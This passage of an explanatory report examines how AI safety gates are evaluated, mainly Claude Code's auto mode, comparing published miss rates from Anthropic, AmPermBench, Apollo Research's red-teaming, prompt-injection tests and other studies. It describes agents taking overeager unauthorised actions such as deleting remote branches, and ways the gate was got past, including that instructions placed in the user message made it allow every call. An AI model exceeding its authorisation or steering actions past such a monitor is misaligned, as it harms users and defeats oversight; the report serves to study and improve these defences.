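Statistical tests for contamination work poorly for this kind of comparison. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three methods on 25 models. One falsely reported contamination when the suspected and comparison cases came from different distributions, as Young's public and new prompts do. Another had too little statistical power at the size of a typical benchmark, and the third gave only a rough indication of where training data came from.

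A better experiment would vary novelty and difficulty separately. Testers could write new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones and have independent reviewers check the match. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the public prompts and 88% of the new ones, memorised prompts would explain very little of the gap. If it caught only 50% of the new ones, contamination would be a much more likely explanation. The guard might also have learned the benchmark's style rather than its individual prompts. *Benchmark Contamination* treats that as contamination too, and new prompts in the same style would not reveal it.

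*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, meaning that it correctly flagged none of the harmful prompts. The paper interprets this as memorisation, which is one possible explanation. Another is that the developers may have built the detector to recognise attempts to override instructions, so it let plain harmful requests through because they were outside its task. Testing it on newly written cases of the kind it was built for would help to decide between these explanations.

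### Withdraw the gate, recalibrate it or correct the claim

If a drop comes from optimism, the team should correct the earlier claim. Correcting the shop's figure from 96% to 91% does not make its gate any less accurate on its own customers' refunds. But if the shop had required 95% for release, the gate never met that standard, and the owner has to decide again whether to use it.

If the mix of cases has changed only in the test, the claim also needs correcting, and the team should report the error rate for each kind of case. If live traffic has changed in the same way, the shop loses more money even though the gate works as before. With 100 improper refunds a month at $150 each, a rise in the miss rate from 8.5% to 22.5% costs another $2,100 a month.

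Recalibration is the right response if some threshold still meets both of the shop's limits on the new cases. For example, the gate might miss 20% of improper refunds and have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% at the old threshold, but miss only 4% and have a false-alarm rate of 2% at a lower one. The shop needs separate cases to confirm the new figures, as the section on thresholds explains.

The case for withdrawing the gate is strong when people have confirmed the labels, the set-up works and no threshold meets both limits on cases the gate will face. If an attacker can produce such cases at will, it matters little that they are rare today. The shop may only need to withdraw the gate from part of its work, for instance by sending all gift-card refunds to an employee. Switching the gate off and allowing everything would usually be worse than keeping it.

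If the gate guards against actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer database, the team should require human approval for those actions until it knows why the metric dropped.

Young's results alone would not justify withdrawing Qwen3Guard from a service that uses it to block openly harmful requests. A company that relies on the model to stop prompts like the new ones has good reason to add another safeguard while checking the labels and the set-up.

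### Why a recovered score proves little

After a bad result, a team may add the failed cases to the tuning set, adjust the gate and report that accuracy on the new source has risen from 78% back to 95%. If the 95% was measured on those same cases, it is a tuning score. Even a list of rules that each match one order number could reach 100% that way.

The chest-trauma study has a milder form of this problem. The model's predicted risks didn't fit the new patients, so the researchers adjusted it to those patients' lower complication rate and reported that it had improved. The adjustment was reasonable, but they measured the improvement on the same patients they had used to adjust the model.

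*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a more useful experiment, which tunes the model on a small part of the difficult cases and then scores it on the rest and on the original test set. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked cases of this kind. If it still fails on the difficult cases, it probably has a deeper weakness. If its score on the original test set falls, the two sets conflict, perhaps because their proportions of labels differ or because only one contains certain accidental patterns.

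In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), researchers tuned a language model on 100 to 300 altered examples from a test of reasoning about tables. Its accuracy rose on the altered test cases but fell on the original ones.

Good scores on both sets can still mislead, because difficult cases from one source often share accidental patterns. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) mentions an earlier suspicion that this kind of tuning had fitted a model to such patterns in the difficult set. If one employee wrote all the shop's gift-card cases, the gate may have learned that employee's phrasing.

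To claim that it has fixed the gate, the shop needs to test it on fresh refunds from the other shop, ideally including gift-card cases written by a different person. It also needs fresh refunds from its own customers to check for new errors.

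## Why did tests of one deployed gate give miss rates from 6% to 81%?

Auto mode, the gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, decides whether the agent's actions run without asking the user. Tests published between March and September 2026 found miss rates from 5.7% to 81.0%. The gate changed during that time, but those two figures came out within weeks of each other. Most of the difference comes from which bad actions the testers used and what they counted as bad.

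### How auto mode decides

An action goes through up to three steps, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026:

1. Fixed rules exempt some actions, which run at once. These include reading and searching files, anything the user's own settings specifically permit, and routine edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. A language model, the classifier, makes a fast check of everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
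3. If the fast check flags the action, the model gets the same prompt again with an instruction to reason carefully first. This slower check decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps instructions planted in a web page away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier often lacks a fact it needs, such as who owns the job the agent is trying to cancel.

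When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

### Anthropic's tests in March

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Error measured | Fast check alone | Whole gate |
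|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

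The slower check removes about 95% of the fast check's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast check had caught.

A 17% miss rate is nine of the 52 actions, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The fast check's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It could be an average over several runs, but the post includes no explanation.

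Anthropic tuned the fast check on the 52 actions and also used them to compare designs, so they were not a held-out set and the 17% miss rate may be optimistic. The classifier performed worse on this set when it was given the agent's messages and tool results. It missed the fewest actions when it was given only the tool calls, but the gate then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The bias from reusing the set is probably smaller than if Anthropic had kept the design with the lowest miss rate, but the post doesn't say how many versions the team tried.

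How Anthropic found the 52 actions may matter more. They come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

The post also doesn't say who decided that the 10,000 actions used to measure the 0.4% false-alarm rate were harmless, or whether they include actions exempt from the classifier. If they do, the rate among actions that reach the classifier is higher.

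Chance can't easily explain why the gate missed a larger share of overeager actions than of leaks, since the interval for the leak miss rate is only about 4% to 7%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Leaks are probably easier to catch because permission is seldom in doubt when an agent sends passwords to an unknown website.

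### AmPermBench's ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target or limits are not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four kinds of task: cancelling jobs, deleting stored files, restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each kind of task has 32 versions, one for each combination of four levels of how specific the request is, four levels of how much the action could affect, and two levels of risk.

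For every request, the researchers listed in advance what the agent could change and what it had to leave alone. In one case, the agent could cancel one old job but had to leave another whose name differed by a single letter. They ran the agent once on each request in a simulated system, and it took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, then judged each action against the lists.

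The gate missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% that allows for several actions coming from one request. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Actions | Unauthorised | Of these, allowed | Authorised | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

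More than a third of the actions were of exempt kinds, so the classifier never received them. An exempt action can sometimes have the same effect as one the classifier would have checked. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this gap in coverage, but the gap raised the miss rate only from 70.3% to 81.0%.

The 70.3% is still about four times Anthropic's 17%. AmPermBench concentrates on whether the user's words authorise acting on a particular target, the question Anthropic had found hardest for the classifier. The answer often depends on facts that appear only in tool results, and blocking more readily wouldn't supply those facts. In the high-risk versions of the tasks, the false-alarm rate was 34.8%, against 9.2% in the low-risk ones, yet the gate still missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions.

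Labelling errors could explain only a small part of the result. People independently labelled 50 of the actions and disagreed with Claude Opus on six. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing those six labels would lower the miss rate to 79.6%. This understates the uncertainty, because the same rate of disagreement over all 253 actions would mean about 30 disputed labels. But even if all 30 were actions counted as misses that people would call authorised, the miss rate would still be 76% (85 of 112). The lists are less certain than the labels, because they are the researchers' interpretation of deliberately unclear requests, and a real user might set some of the limits differently.

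Ji and colleagues say their finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the workload is fundamentally different, and they warn against applying their result to ordinary use. The miss rate also differed between tasks, with 53.1% for cancelling jobs and 92.9% for deleting stored files.

### Auto mode against 1,053 testers

The next figures appeared in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment and to approve or refuse its actions. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands:

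| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The difference is statistically significant (McNemar's test gives 782, and the threshold is 3.84). The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

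Chance doesn't explain the difference, but the testers weren't risking their own code. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own database, although they approve 97% of prompts in real use.

Auto mode's miss rate of 11% would have an interval of about 9% to 13% if all 1,053 commands were different. Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands the study used. If it showed each of 20 commands to about 50 testers, the result would be much weaker evidence about other commands. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for auto mode in these sessions, so it isn't clear how much harmless work the gate would have stopped.

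Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A language model graded them and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These aren't miss rates, because they don't count the harmful actions the gate stopped. The comparison would be misleading if people choose manual approval for riskier work, or if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons.

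### Apollo Research's private attacks

The same post reports a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic advice and a set of attacks that had got past the gate. Anthropic then changed the gate, mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

Apollo tested the changed gate on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old miss rate on the private set was m, then

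new miss rate = 0.5m + 0.02(1 − m)

An old rate of 12% would fall to 7.8%, but one of 5% would fall only to 4.4%. If the old rate was below about 4%, the change would have made the gate worse.

Anthropic reports a fall from 12% to 7% across both sets together, including the attacks it had used to improve the gate, but doesn't give the old rate for the private set alone. The result on the private set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, although Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks that set contained. Some of the gains and losses may be random, which could be checked by rerunning the old version.

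Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks are more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the campaign as a pilot for developing methods and gives no miss rates. It lists problems for developers of such gates, including how to decide what it means for a user to authorise an action. That problem also caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March.

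### No successful attack in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they are ten runs each of 72 scenarios. Counting scenarios instead gives a limit of 4.1% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten attempts. Testing three models on the same scenarios doesn't lower that limit for any one of them.

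The result also gives almost no information about the gate's miss rate, because the agents hardly ever completed an attack even without the gate. With auto mode switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks optimised against the newer models might succeed more often.

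OpenAI's agent fell for more attacks than Claude did, so its gate had more to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, fell for 19.03% of the attempts (137 of 720) with full access and 5.83% (42) with Codex's reviewing model switched on. The reviewing model therefore cut successful attacks by about 69%, although the remaining 42 could come from as few as five scenarios. Comparing 5.83% with Claude's zero doesn't show which company has the better gate, because the agents differ too. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of its gate by the time the results appeared.

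Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Later tests by outside researchers

In *Ajar* (September 2026), Sharma, Lin and colleagues measured how many unnecessary actions a gate would permit. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, and for each one generated tool calls that the task doesn't need. When the task is to raise a standing rent payment, for example, unnecessary calls include checking the account balance as well as sending money to a stranger.

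Auto mode allowed 54% of the unnecessary calls. It allowed 30%, with an interval of 26% to 34%, when the researchers weighted the calls by harm, counting an irreversible payment to someone else 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. In each of three runs, it refused four to eight of the 316 calls that were legitimate for their tasks, or 1.3% to 2.5%. Four other defences using the same language model allowed a smaller harm-weighted share of the unnecessary calls, 8% to 11%, but refused 5% to 32% of the legitimate ones.

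The 54% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because many of the unnecessary calls are harmless and auto mode isn't designed to stop those. A closer comparison is the 12.7% miss rate on AgentDojo's own attacks, where auto mode would have permitted the actions needed for 74 of 581. The labels for these attacks are also more reliable, because the benchmark's own software can confirm that such a call achieves the attacker's goal, whereas 73% of all labels in the study rest on the researchers' rules alone.

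Auto mode isn't available outside Claude Code, so Sharma and colleagues had to get the agent to propose each call. They requested it in the system prompt, the instructions an agent receives before the user's messages. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the call then counted as something the user wanted. The agent sometimes didn't make the requested call, and the results omit those cases.

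Repeated runs on identical input disagreed on 4% to 5% of verdicts. If verdicts on Apollo's attacks varied similarly, that could explain the 2% of catches that the improved gate lost and some of the gains.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October through the official Claude Code program, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another developer's model as the agent, so their results describe auto mode's rules and prompts, not the gate that customers use. They also counted tasks that ended in harm instead of actions that the gate missed. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the six existing systems they tested, including auto mode, had harmful outcomes in 35% to 94% of cases. A gate that judges only the text of a command is unlikely to catch the harm when the safe and dangerous versions look the same.

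The gate has also changed. Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual classifier, whereas the March post named Sonnet 4.6. The gate still exempts routine edits but sends changes to a list of protected files to the classifier. AmPermBench measured the 81% miss rate on the April version, so repeating the test on the current version could give a different result.

### Which figures can be compared

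These are the miss rates for the whole gate, from lowest to highest, with the classifier-only figure from AmPermBench for comparison:

| Bad actions in the test | Who ran it | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks in real sessions, after changes to the gate | Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Not published | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, with a vendor | 1,053 | 11% |
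| AgentDojo's attacks | Sharma and colleagues | 581 | 12.7% |
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Actions beyond an ambiguous request, classifier only | Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70.3% |
| The same, including exempt actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81.0% |

Two figures can be compared directly when the cases are the same and only one thing differs. The testers and auto mode faced the same commands, so the gate caught more of them than the testers did. The last two rows come from one set of runs, so they show the effect of the exemptions. Apollo's private set compares two versions of the gate on the same attacks, apart from the random variation. Anthropic's two miss rates from March come from different cases but the same gate, so they show that it handled leaks better than overeager actions.

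Other pairs of rows differ in several ways at once. The March cases involved unclear permission and the August commands were clearly dangerous, so the drop in miss rate from 17% to 11% does not show that auto mode improved. The 17% and 81% rates could both be accurate for their own cases, so 81% should not be treated as a correction of 17%.

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests, and those gave miss rates of 5.7% to 17%, while the independent ones gave 12.7% and 81%. A company has reason to prefer tests that its product passes, and outside researchers have reason to look for cases where it fails. The numbers from Apollo and Trajectory Labs are also public only through Anthropic's post. This doesn't make the results Anthropic published wrong, and they include the unflattering 17%.

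### The missing measurement

No test so far has measured how often auto mode misses a bad action in daily use. A random audit of current sessions, like the one described in the section on labels, would measure this if it also covered exempt and blocked actions.

The fast check can help reviewers find the rare bad actions. In the March figures, the fast check flagged and the slower check then cleared about 8% of real actions. About six in ten of the misses on the 52 overeager actions were also flagged and then cleared. Reviewers could therefore judge a larger share of the flagged and cleared actions than of the rest, and weight the results accordingly. Anthropic already has sessions from users who agreed to this kind of analysis, and an outside organisation could do the labelling.

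The audit would show whether the miss rate in ordinary work is closer to 17% or to 81%, and how many of the misses involve exempt actions. If most do, a better classifier would help very little, and Anthropic would have to change which actions reach it.
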